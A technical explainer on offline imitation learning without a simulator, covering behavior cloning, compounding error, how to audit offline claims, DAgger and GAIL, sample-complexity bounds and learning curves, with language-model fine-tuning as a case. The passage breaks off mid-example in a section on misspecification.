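# Imitation learning without a simulator: sample efficiency, computing time and the safety case for learning from recorded demonstrations

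## What it means to learn from demonstrations without a simulator

Imitation learning is a group of machine-learning methods that train a system to act by copying recorded behavior. The person or system recorded is called the demonstrator (many papers say "expert", although the demonstrator need not be good at the task). An imitation learner gets only examples of what the demonstrator did and no reward, unlike in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and adjusts to a numerical reward. Engineers have used imitation learning to steer vehicles since the late 1980s, and developers of language models use a form of it whenever they train a model on example answers.

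Offline imitation learning is the most restricted form of imitation learning. The program learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and cannot practice in a simulator, try actions in the real world or ask the demonstrator further questions. This restriction is often unavoidable. A hospital may have years of records of what its doctors did, but it cannot let a partly trained program try out treatments on patients.

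### The basic terms

A commuter drives the same twenty-minute route to work every morning in a car with a camera and a recorder. Ten times a second, the recorder stores the camera image and the position of the steering wheel. Each image is a situation (a "state" in the technical literature), and each wheel position is an action. One morning's drive is a trajectory. It contains 12,000 decisions, a number called the horizon and written H.

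A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The commuter follows one without having written it down, and training aims to produce another that drives in much the same way. A rollout is a run in which the learned policy steers. Each step of a rollout is an interaction, in which the learner acts and then observes what happens next, either in the world or in a simulator. One rollout of the commute therefore consists of 12,000 interactions.

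Comparing the learned policy with the commuter requires a score. Suppose the car earns one point for each decision at which it is properly in its lane, and the commuter averages 11,950 points a drive while the learned policy averages 11,300. The policy's regret is the difference, 650 points. The score is used only to judge the result, and the learner never receives it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines regret this way and stresses that the demonstrator need not act optimally. Low regret therefore does not guarantee good driving. If the commuter brakes late at the roundabout, a policy that also brakes late incurs no regret for it.

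The simplest way to obtain a policy from recordings is behavior cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary prediction: given this image, what did the commuter do? The usual measure of success is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the recorded action. Say the wheel has only three positions and the commuter turned left. A policy that gave "left" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, while one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the total over all recorded pairs of situation s and action a as small as possible:

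minimize over θ: Σ −log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. When there are few enough situations to list, the solution can be found by counting, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Rethinking ValueDice*. If the commuter went left at a fork on seven mornings out of ten, the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7 there. The sum has no term for a situation that never occurs in the recordings, so training doesn't penalize anything the policy does there. A neural network will extrapolate from images that look similar.

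### Why small errors can grow

The commuter keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings show the road only from there. Suppose the learned policy steers slightly too far right at one bend and the car ends up half a meter nearer the verge. The camera image is now unlike any in the recordings, so the next steering command is close to a guess. If the guess is poor, the car moves further out, where the recordings help even less.

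Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it acts. It can cause compounding error, in which early mistakes put the policy in unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) produced both effects in video games. In the first game, they trained a program to steer a kart around a track floating in space, where the kart falls if it leaves the track. Adding more laps by the human player did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and none showed a recovery from a mistake. In the second game, a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle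 because no recording showed how to continue from that position. Both learners were simple linear models. A modern network would probably extrapolate better, but it would still have no examples of recovery to learn from.

How much this matters depends on the task. Li and colleagues found that behavior cloning, with a standard safeguard against overfitting, nearly matched the demonstrator on common simulated walking tasks after a single demonstration. They attributed this to the tasks, in which each action has one fixed result and runs start from a narrow range of positions.

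### Kinds of access

Most methods that improve on behavior cloning do so by using something besides the demonstrations. Whether a method "needs no simulator" depends on what else it uses.

| Access | What the learner can obtain | On the commute |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | The demonstrator's recorded situations and actions | The commuter's own drives |
| Auxiliary data | Recorded behavior from other, often less skilled, sources | Drives by the neighbors, good and bad |
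| Known dynamics | The probability of every next situation, for any situation and action | Exact equations for car, road and traffic |
| A simulator | One sampled next situation for each action tried | A driving game that reproduces the road |
| The real environment | What actually follows each action | The car itself, in traffic |
| A demonstrator who answers questions | The demonstrator's choice in situations outside the recordings | The commuter in the passenger seat |

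A method that uses auxiliary data is still offline, because the data is recorded before training begins, but someone has to produce the recordings. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) presents a method for learning from good and bad examples together, and several of its test datasets mix a demonstrator's runs with runs of random actions. Random runs are easy to record with a simulated cheetah, but nobody would agree to record random driving on a public road.

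Known dynamics and a simulator are closely related. Anyone who has the full probabilities can build a simulator from them, whereas a simulator produces one sample at a time, so estimating the probabilities takes many runs. A method that estimates a model of the dynamics from the recordings is still offline, because the model adds no new information about the world. However, the model's predictions about anything the recordings left out will be wrong or invented.

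In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) distinguish three standard settings. In the *no-interaction* setting, the learner has N trajectories, each from an independent run by the demonstrator, and may not interact further. The *known-transition* setting adds exact knowledge of the dynamics and of how runs begin. It is meant for fields like robotics, where accurate models or simulators exist but nobody can write down a good reward. In the *active* setting, the learner starts with no dataset but interacts for N runs and can ask the demonstrator what to do along the way. Interacting means submitting a situation and an action and receiving the next situation, while the reward stays hidden. Their worst-case bounds, which the next section explains, show no gain from asking the demonstrator rather than using recordings, but a real gain from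 knowing the dynamics.

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) set a stricter standard, with medicine in mind. Their *strictly batch* setting has no rewards, no knowledge of the dynamics and no further interaction. This is close to the no-interaction setting, although they assume only separate pairs of situation and action, without the situation that came next. Their standard is stricter because they also want a good method to use no model of the dynamics, not even a learned one, and to avoid relying on off-policy evaluation inside its training loop. Off-policy evaluation means estimating, from recordings of one policy, how a different policy would perform. They object to it because such estimates can be very noisy, not because it requires a simulator, and in their table of methods they accordingly list several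 that rely on it as able to run offline. A reader who only wants to know whether a method needs a simulator can accept these methods and consider the noise separately.

### Auditing a claim that a method needs no simulator

Authors use "offline" to mean different things, so seeing the word in a title is little help in classifying a method. The following procedure works for any method whose training objective is public.

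1. List every quantity the algorithm computes during training. For each, ask where its samples come from: the demonstrator's recordings, auxiliary recordings, a learned model, or runs of the policy under training. An average over situations that the current policy visits is the warning sign, and the description must explain how the algorithm gets it without running the policy.
2. Look for facts about the environment that the programmer supplied by hand.
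3. Ask how the developers chose the settings (learning rate, network size, penalty weights), and by what score.
4. Ask what decided when training stopped and which saved version of the policy they kept.

Step 2 can catch methods that seem to be offline. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) examines offline reinforcement learning, a related field in which the fixed recordings include rewards. Some of the field's methods train inside a learned model of the world, so they seem not to need the real environment. But earlier implementations copied the rule for ending a run from that environment. In the commute example, this would amount to telling the learner exactly what counts as a crash. Jackson and colleagues kept the shortcut so that their results stayed comparable, but advised others to drop it.

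Using rollouts only to measure a finished policy does not count against a method. Jarrett and colleagues trained each policy for a fixed 10,000 iterations and then measured it over 300 live runs, which is harmless as long as the scores do not influence what they train next. Their method also draws artificial situations during training, but it draws them from the policy network rather than from an environment, so it passes step 1. They took most of the settings for this sampling procedure from earlier work and added a step size that they found to work well. Step 3 involves checking what measure they used to judge that step size.

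Behavior cloning computes only the log loss on recorded pairs, all of which come from the demonstrator. The other steps, such as deciding when to stop training, can also be done without rollouts. For their cloning baseline in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained on 70 percent of the recorded pairs and stopped when the error on the remaining 30 percent no longer fell.

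Behavior cloning does not itself require a simulator, but this study used one to tune it. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) trained 200 cloned policies with different settings on each of 114 datasets. It set the length of training for all its methods by increasing it on a few test datasets until rewards leveled off, and measuring those rewards required rollouts. After tuning, cloning was far more competitive than in earlier rankings, where it often sat near the bottom. This finding is valuable for comparing methods, but a reader without a simulator could not have tuned this way and should not expect the tuned score, except to the extent that the default settings Omi and colleagues derived carry over to the new task.

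Ho and Ermon proposed **GAIL** (generative adversarial imitation learning) in the same paper. It trains two networks against each other. In each round, the current policy runs in the environment, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's situations and actions from the demonstrator's, and the policy then shifts toward behavior that the second network would classify as the demonstrator's. Half of the data for that comparison comes from rollouts, so GAIL fails at step 1.

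GAIL needs far too much interaction to train without a simulator. Li and colleagues say it needs about 3 million environment steps on the standard locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to walk or run. Ho and Ermon's original experiments used more: 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million, on four of these tasks, and 75 million on a simulated humanoid. At ten decisions a second, even 3 million steps would mean letting an unfinished policy drive 250 commutes of 20 minutes each. Ho and Ermon note that GAIL needed about as much interaction as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrator from rewards.

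In return, GAIL needs very few demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged jumping robot, a cloned policy scored 51 when trained on four short excerpts from the demonstrator's runs. GAIL scored 3,614 with the same excerpts, slightly above the demonstrator's own 3,571. On Reacher, a simulated arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The GAIL paper's abstract correctly describes learning "without interaction with the expert", since GAIL never queries the demonstrator. But GAIL does interact with the environment, and a reader who checks only for the word "interaction" may miss the difference.

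You can't always tell from a method's name whether it is offline. ValueDICE, a descendant of GAIL, rewrites the comparison between the policy and the demonstrations so that it needs no fresh runs. Li and colleagues describe one version that mixes in samples from the policy's own past runs and another that sets the share of these samples to zero, and only the second, which uses demonstrations alone, is offline.

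Ross and colleagues designed **DAgger**, short for dataset aggregation, to counter compounding error. It starts with behavior cloning on the demonstrator's runs. The learned policy then acts, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the policy reached. DAgger adds these new pairs to the dataset, trains again on all of it, and repeats the cycle. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats DAgger as behavior cloning with an interactive data-collection loop. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the floating track.

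The audit shows two requirements that a fixed dataset cannot meet. The learned policy must be run to produce the situations, and a demonstrator must still be available to label them. In the commute example, the car would have to drift toward the verge under the learned policy's control while the commuter called out how to steer.

**A nominally offline method tuned by rollouts** passes steps 1 and 2 and fails at step 3. This case is common and hard to spot, because papers tend to treat tuning as a technical detail. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers on offline reinforcement learning in effect train a set of policies with different settings, run them all in the environment, and report the best. They separate four practices:

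- training one policy and deploying it unchanged, which they call zero-shot;
- choosing among several policies by trial runs before deployment;
- choosing among several policies by their results after deployment;
- continuing to train a single policy on new data once it is in use.

Strictly speaking, only zero-shot training needs no interaction. When developers use trial runs to choose among policies before deployment, Jackson and colleagues propose counting those runs as a budget and reporting performance as a function of it. Testing twenty combinations of settings with ten rollouts each takes 200 commutes by policies of unknown quality, not far below GAIL's 250.

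*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies policies that decide how long a bus should wait at a stop to keep the gaps between buses even. The researchers first chose settings by simulating how each policy would perform, which they call "a common approach". They then acknowledged that a real operator could not do this, since a bad policy would disrupt the service, and turned to a selection method that uses only historical data. The final section on testing covers such methods, which also need checking. According to *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the tools that estimate a policy's performance from recordings have their own settings, which developers have tuned online.

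Imitation learning researchers also tune settings separately for each task. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) reports that the developers of MAHALO, an offline method, tuned one of its thresholds for every environment. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* lists settings for eighteen combinations of task and dataset, with one weight ranging from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 3 to 30. Such a list is a reason to ask whether unreported rollouts guided the choice of settings, though held-out recordings could have guided it instead. Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that using different settings for each task means using a different method for each task. They would count the permitted range of settings as part of the method and keep that range the same across tasks.

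### The language-model case

Text generation can be described in the same terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the finished response. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on fixed example responses, is behavior cloning with log loss. Foster and colleagues therefore include text generation among their imitation-learning experiments.

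The dynamics, however, differ from a car's. When a model adds a token, the next situation is always the old text plus that token. This rule is known, and applying it requires no simulator or contact with the world. Plain text generation therefore belongs to what Rajaraman and colleagues call the known-transition setting, and the audit of the same algorithm has a different result. A GAIL-style method, which has to run the current policy repeatedly, cannot be used for a car without a simulator, but for text it needs only computing time.

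A fixed dataset does not include the demonstrator's response to the model's own text. Suppose an example response solves an algebra problem in ten correct lines, but the model gets a sign wrong in line three of its own attempt. The dataset contains what the demonstrator wrote after a correct third line, but not whether they would have gone back, crossed something out or started again after the wrong one. Sampling more attempts from the model produces more wrong third lines without adding the demonstrator's responses to them.

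In an older experiment, Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on handwritten words, which a program read letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. They called the dynamics "deterministic and trivial", since the program merely passes its own output forward. Reading each letter on its own gave 82 percent accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as a clue gave 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which used the program's own guesses as clues during training, gave 85.5 percent. DAgger needed no human to answer questions, because the correct fifth letter of a word doesn't depend on the program's guess at the fourth, so the existing labels covered every mistake the program could make. In open-ended writing, the right continuation does depend on the text so far, and a fixed set of responses shows how to continue only the text that the demonstrator wrote.

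Developers can fill the gap by querying a demonstrator. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model judges each step. As in the active setting, this requires a demonstrator that answers questions, but here it is a program available at any hour. The student's mistakes do no damage while they stay inside the training run.

The dynamics are also known without a simulator only while the model is generating text. Once it sends a command to another program, searches the web or waits for a user's reply, the next situation contains something that the model did not write and that can't be predicted by appending tokens. For example, a coding agent that runs a test receives the test's output. Training the agent on its own runs therefore requires a working copy of the software, which is effectively a simulator. Training a customer-service model this way would need real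 or simulated customers.

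## Estimating how many demonstrations are needed

Theorists have published formulas for estimating in advance how many demonstrations will be enough, but for the same small task their results can differ by a factor of seventy. The formulas rest on different assumptions about the task, and what is counted can vary from paper to paper.

### What to count

In the commute example, one morning's drive is a single trajectory of 12,000 situation-action pairs. These pairs hold much less information than 12,000 pairs from separate mornings would, because each camera image looks almost the same as the one a tenth of a second later. Doubling the frame rate would double the number of pairs but teach the learner almost nothing new. Theorists therefore usually count trajectories, which are independent of one another.

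Besides demonstrations, interactive methods can require environment steps and queries to the demonstrator. One DAgger run on the commute takes 12,000 environment steps, and the commuter has to supply the right wheel position for all 12,000 images. A paper that counts runs would record this as one run, the same as an ordinary drive, even though labeling images from a car that someone else is steering is harder than driving to work. GAIL scores much higher than behavior cloning with the same number of demonstrations on a task like Hopper, but a chart of score against number of demonstrations leaves out the millions of environment steps GAIL needs.

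*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares methods in a table with separate columns for demonstrations and interactions. The scores had to be converted to one scale because some papers allow one point per decision, so a run can earn up to H points, while others cap the whole run at one point. A regret of 1 on the first scale is a regret of 1/H on the second, so the same theorem can contain H² in one paper and H in another.

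### Why regret can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose that a learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction e of the situations on the demonstrator's own runs. With one point per decision, it would seem natural to expect a loss of about e × H points per run. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, two of the researchers behind DAgger, showed that the loss can be much larger. Rajaraman and colleagues give a short version of the argument:

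1. The policy makes its first mistake at decision t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), which is at most e.
2. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so it loses the point for that decision and for every later one, or H − t + 1 points.
3. Summing over all decisions gives at most e × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = e × H(H + 1)/2, which is no more than e × H².

With H = 100 and one mistake per thousand decisions, a policy would lose 0.1 points by the simple estimate and about 5 in the worst case. The gap widens as the horizon grows. On the 12,000-decision commute, a policy that errs once in a million decisions would lose 0.012 points by the simple estimate and about 72 in the worst case.

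The argument depends on step 2. If a car drifts toward the verge but steers back, it loses only a few points, and its regret stays close to e × H. The argument also takes e as given and does not show how many demonstrations are needed to make e small. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that H² cannot be improved, a cloned policy makes no mistakes after a single demonstration.

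### Bounds for three kinds of access

Rajaraman and colleagues therefore asked how regret depends on N, the number of recorded trajectories. They assume a task with a finite number of situations, S, and let the demonstrator follow a different rule at each of the H decisions. In the simplest case the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation at the same point in the run.

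A cloned policy then copies the demonstrator perfectly in every situation the recordings cover, so it can make mistakes only in the others. A situation that occurs with probability p is missing from all N recordings with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of meeting an unrecorded situation. This product is always below 0.4/N, because the more often a situation occurs, the less likely it is to be missing. Summed over S situations, the error rate e is therefore at most about S/N. Substituting this into the classical argument gives a regret of at most about S × H²/N.

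They also proved that no other method can do better on every task. In their worst case, only one action is right in each situation. The right action leads to a new situation drawn at random, and any other action leads to a dead end where the run earns nothing more. Most situations are so rare that each turns up about once in N draws. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the H² comes from. At each decision, the learner has a chance of about S/N of meeting an unfamiliar situation, so the chance that it has made a mistake by decision t is about S × t/N. It loses one point for each decision after a mistake, so its expected loss is roughly the sum of S × t/N over all H decisions, which is proportional to S × H²/N.

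The table gives the best regret they could guarantee in each of the three settings, leaving out constant factors.

| Setting | Deterministic demonstrator | Demonstrator who varies at random |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction: N recorded runs | S × H² / N | S × H² × log(N) / N |
| Active: N runs with questions to the demonstrator | S × H² / N | S × H² × log(N) / N |
| Known dynamics: N recorded runs | S × H^1.5 / N | S × H² × log(N) / N |

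The first two rows are the same because being able to ask questions doesn't reduce the number of runs a learner needs in the worst-case task. A learner that departs from the demonstrator's answer lands in the dead end, where further answers teach it nothing useful. The most informative thing it can do is follow the demonstrator's answer at every decision, which just produces another demonstration. The proof covers tasks where mistakes are permanent, so questions may still help on a road where the car can steer back.

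Knowing the dynamics helps because the learner can plan a way back. MIMIC-MD, the method that Rajaraman and colleagues propose, splits the recordings into two halves. It copies the demonstrator exactly in every situation that occurs in the first half. For the remaining situations, it calculates where each possible choice of actions would lead and picks the one that best reproduces how often the demonstrator reached each situation in the second half. The 2021 paper shows that the method runs in reasonable (polynomial) time and that no method can improve on the power 1.5 in general. The improvement applies only to deterministic demonstrators.

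### When the length of the run stops mattering

For years, many researchers took the H² result as a reason to avoid behavior cloning on long tasks. By counting whole runs instead of single decisions, Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic dependence on H disappears under conditions common in practice.

Suppose again that the demonstrator is deterministic, and that the learned policy disagrees with it at least once in a fraction d of runs. In all other runs the two act identically and get the same score. A disagreement lowers a run's score by at most R, the highest total score possible in any run. Regret is therefore at most R × d, however many decisions a run contains. Covariate shift does not affect this bound, because the policy and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so d is the same whether it is measured on the demonstrator's runs or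 the policy's own.

Training with log loss keeps d small. Adding up the log losses along a run gives minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would take that entire sequence of actions. Minimizing the sum therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, as wholes, most likely. Standard results for this kind of estimate limit how far the learned distribution over trajectories can be from the demonstrator's. If the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

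regret ≤ 8 × R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and its logarithm measures how much information the recordings must contain to identify the right one. If each policy is a table that assigns one of A actions to each of S situations, ln|Π| is S × ln A. Neural networks have no such simple count, so other measures of complexity replace ln|Π|.

The classical analysis gives an extra factor of H because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. It estimates e as if every bad run were wrong at every decision, then calculates the drop in performance as if each bad run contained a single mistake. A loss that just counts wrong actions can also avoid the extra factor, but only if training fits the recordings perfectly. Foster and colleagues show that a small remaining training error can bring the factor back with that loss, but not with log loss.

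The bound contains no H, but two of its terms can grow with H:

- **The total reward, R.** If a run earns one point for a correct final answer, R is 1 at any length. If it earns a point per decision, R equals H, and regret can grow in proportion to the horizon.
- **The size of the policy class.** If one policy serves all time steps, as a single neural network normally does, ln|Π| need not grow with H. If each time step has its own separate policy, ln|Π| is proportional to H. With a point per decision, this brings back H².

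Learning is slower when the demonstrator's choices vary at random. Regret then falls in proportion to 1/√N instead of 1/N, where N is the number of trajectories, so halving it takes four times as many trajectories. The size of the 1/√N term depends on how much the demonstrator's choices affect the expected score. For example, a commuter who picks at random between two equally good routes adds nothing to this term.

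Random errors in the recordings are a harder problem if the learner must match how the demonstrator would perform without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of trajectories needed can then grow exponentially with H. The next section covers this case.

### When asking the demonstrator helps

DAgger's advantage depends on how much a single mistake can lower the score. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the largest expected loss from taking one wrong action and then letting the demonstrator act for the rest of the run. For example, μ is 3 if the commuter can take the wheel after any bad steering command and lose at most 3 points, but it is close to the full score if one bad command can put the car in a river.

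For a single policy used at every time step, the standard guarantee for DAgger is a regret of about μ × H × ln|Π|/N, compared with R × ln|Π|/N for behavior cloning with log loss. With one point per decision, R equals H, so DAgger has the better bound only if μ is well below 1, meaning that a wrong action loses much less reward than a single decision earns. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on behavior cloning across all policy classes, even when mistakes are easy to correct.

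DAgger does better if each time step has its own policy. Its bound is then about μ × ln|Π|/N, which beats behavior cloning's when μ is clearly smaller than R. With μ = 3 and R = 100, DAgger needs roughly a thirtieth as many runs. However, Foster and colleagues say that virtually all empirical work shares parameters across time steps instead.

They also built two-decision tasks in which DAgger needs only a handful of runs, while the number offline methods need can be made arbitrarily large. The demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can repair any first one. An offline learner has to imitate the complicated pattern, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair. They call the example "somewhat contrived", but something similar could happen wherever a demonstrator has elaborate habits that hardly affect the result.

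All of these comparisons count trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count single answers instead and reach a different conclusion. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one situation at random, asks the demonstrator about that situation alone and updates the policy. They show that STAGGER has the better guarantee if one answer takes as much work as C recorded pairs and C is much smaller than R/μ. For example, if a run can earn 100 points and a mistake loses at most 2, R/μ is 50, so an answer can take as much work as several recorded pairs and still be worth asking for.

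Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated movement tasks with 1,000 decisions per run, repeating each experiment ten times. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labeled situations. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. But each label requires a new rollout, so collecting 1,000 labels can take up to a million environment steps. STAGGER is therefore attractive when the demonstrator's time is scarce and a simulator is readily available, but it can't be used with recordings alone.

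### Tests of the theory

To test whether horizon matters in practice, Foster and colleagues trained cloned policies on runs of different lengths. They used a neural network as the demonstrator in each task and gave the learner the same architecture with random weights, so it could in principle match the demonstrator exactly. They also rescaled the rewards so that longer runs did not have a higher total reward.

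The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 decisions in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, and in Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots at enemy ships. With the same number of trajectories, regret was about the same at every length in Walker2d and fell slightly as runs got longer in Beamrider. The researchers suggest that longer runs helped because they contain more situation-action pairs, although the theory does not guarantee this benefit.

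In the text-generation task, a small language model had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every open bracket was closed in the right order. The horizon was the number of brackets still to be written, and a run scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here regret increased with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, because the model must keep track of more open brackets in a longer string. As evidence, they show that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator network's weights also grew with the horizon. This fits the theory, since a more complicated demonstrator requires a larger policy class, but the measure is only a rough proxy for ln|Π|. A developer will seldom know in advance whether longer runs of a task require a more complicated policy.

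In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on larger language models, using an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems. They made each teacher by training a base model with reinforcement learning, then trained a student from the same base model. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought the student to the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher judges the student's own attempts, was no more accurate and no faster. This setup favors fine-tuning because the student starts as an earlier version of its teacher. When the student could not represent the teacher, fine-tuning fell well short, as the next section discusses.

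### A worked example

An example task has 50 situations, 4 possible actions and 100 decisions per run. Each correct decision earns one point, and the target is a regret of 1 point out of 100. Setting each bound equal to 1 and solving for N, ignoring constant factors, gives three very different estimates of the number of demonstrations needed.

| Assumptions | Calculation | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
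| No interaction; the rule may change at every decision | 50 × 100² | 500,000 |
| The same, with known dynamics | 50 × 100^1.5 | 50,000 |
| No interaction; one deterministic rule for all decisions | 100 × 50 × ln 4 | about 7,000 |

These figures are consistent because they apply to different kinds of rule. The learner has to find the right action for 5,000 combinations of situation and time if the rule can change at every decision, but for only 50 situations if the rule stays the same. When the rule can change, ln|Π| in the formula of Foster and colleagues is 100 times larger, and the formula gives about 700,000 trajectories, close to the figure in the first row.

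The 50,000 trajectories in the second row are enough only if the dynamics are already known exactly. The 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues includes a method that learns the dynamics through interaction. For this example, its guarantee requires the same 50,000 demonstrations plus about ten billion runs in the environment. For learning from rewards alone, the reinforcement learning formula that Rajaraman and colleagues quote in their 2021 paper gives 200 million runs, which is 400 times the number of demonstrations in the first row.

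A developer can't use any of these figures to decide how much data to collect, because the missing constants are large enough to change the order of the rows. Restoring the factor of 8 and requiring a 95 percent chance of success raises the 7,000 trajectories to about 58,000, more than the 50,000 in the row above.

The bounds also have to hold for the hardest task that fits the assumptions, and most tasks are easier. If a single run passed through all 50 situations, that one demonstration would reveal a fixed deterministic rule completely. The same formula therefore covers tasks that need one demonstration and tasks that need thousands. A real task also has no obvious value for S, since a car's camera almost never records the same image twice.

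The formulas are still useful for comparing conditions. They show that using one policy for all time steps can save a lot of data, that knowing the exact dynamics helps, and that a consistent demonstrator is easier to copy than one who varies. To find out how many demonstrations are needed, a developer has to measure how performance improves as the dataset grows.

### Measuring a learning curve

A learning curve shows how good a policy becomes with different amounts of training data. A developer can make one from a pilot set of recordings, without a simulator:

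1. Set aside some complete trajectories, chosen at random, for testing. Splitting the data by single pairs would put nearly identical images in both the training and test sets and make the policy look better than it is.
2. Shuffle the remaining trajectories and form nested subsets of, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, each containing all of the previous one. Nesting makes it easier to see the effect of the added data.
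3. Train a new policy from scratch on each subset by the same procedure. Use a separate validation set to decide when to stop.
4. Repeat with several different shuffles to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. Plot the test results against the number of trajectories, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Log loss on the test trajectories is the usual measure. In one Walker2d training run, Foster and colleagues found that it tracked the policy's actual reward closely. When they trained with squared error instead, policies with nearly the same loss sometimes earned quite different rewards.

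If the demonstrator is deterministic and the actions are discrete, the fraction of test runs with at least one disagreement is more informative. Multiplying this fraction by R gives an upper limit on regret, by the argument about whole runs above. Suppose the fraction is 16 percent with 100 training trajectories, 8 percent with 200 and 4 percent with 400. If a run can earn up to 100 points, regret at 400 trajectories is at most about 4 points. The fraction halves with each doubling of the data, so about 1,600 trajectories should bring it to 1 percent. Collecting 800 first would be a wise way to check that the trend continues.

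The test set also has to be large enough. If a policy agrees with the demonstrator throughout 300 test runs, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the policy would disagree in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

On logarithmic axes, error that falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, appears as a straight line with a slope of −1. For a demonstrator who varies at random, the theory predicts a slope of −1/2, which means that each doubling of N removes only about 30 percent of the error.

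The curve can level off for several reasons. Log loss cannot fall below the level set by the demonstrator's variation. If the commuter turns left at a fork on 70 percent of mornings for no visible reason, the best possible average loss at that fork is 0.61, and a policy that reaches it has nothing more to learn there. The curve will also flatten if the model is too simple to match the demonstrator. Training a larger model on the largest subset can help distinguish these two causes. If the test loss drops, the original model was at least part of the problem.

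Counting disagreements does not work for continuous actions such as steering angles, because two values almost never match exactly. Every run then contains a disagreement, so the limit on regret is the full score. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, round continuous actions to a fixed set of values, but their guarantee also requires stable dynamics and a smooth policy, both explained in a later section.

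A learning curve predicts the benefit of more data only if the new data comes from the same conditions as the old. A developer who records a commute from June to August may find the curve flat after 60 mornings. Another 60 summer mornings would add little, but the first recordings on snow could still improve the policy a great deal.

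## When the demonstrator errs or the learner cannot match it

Foster and colleagues showed that the number of demonstrations need not grow with the length of the run, but their formula assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and that the recordings show the behavior the developer wants. Real projects often violate one or both assumptions, because a small network can't reproduce everything a large one does and people make mistakes while being recorded. The number of demonstrations needed can then rise steeply with the length of the run, and sometimes no number is enough.

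### When no policy in the class matches the demonstrator

Misspecification means that no policy in the learner's policy class matches the demonstrator. For example, a learner with only a camera cannot respond to a siren a human driver heard. A learner that sees only the current image cannot copy a driver who remembers a road sign from a minute ago. Language-model developers knowingly accept misspecification when they train a small model on a large model's answers.

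Some mismatch is then unavoidable, but training may also miss the best policy in the class and settle on a much worse one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse it can be. They measure the gap between demonstrator and policy by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole runs:

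D² = Σ over all runs (√p(run) − √q(run))²

Here p and q are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the policy produce a given run. D² is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they never produce the same run. When every run scores between 0 and 1, regret is at most D. A training method has approximation ratio C if, apart from an error that vanishes with more data,

D²(learned policy) ≤ C × D²(best policy in the class)

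For log loss, C can grow in proportion to H, and more data does not prevent this. Suppose the best available policy has a D² of 0.0001, so its regret is at most 0.01. Ignoring constants, C is 100 on a task with 100 decisions, so the learned policy could have a D² of 0.01 and a regret of 0.1. With 10,000 decisions, the bound on D² rises to 1, and the guarantee no longer rules out any result.

The growth arises because log loss has no upper limit. For example, a developer might have only two candidate policies for the commute, and roadworks might force the commuter to take a diversion on one morning in a thousand.

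- **Policy A** copies the commuter perfectly on ordinary mornings, but on the diversion it gives each of the commuter's actions a probability of only 1/20. One diversion adds a log loss of 12,000 × ln 20, or about 36,000, which averages 36 per morning.
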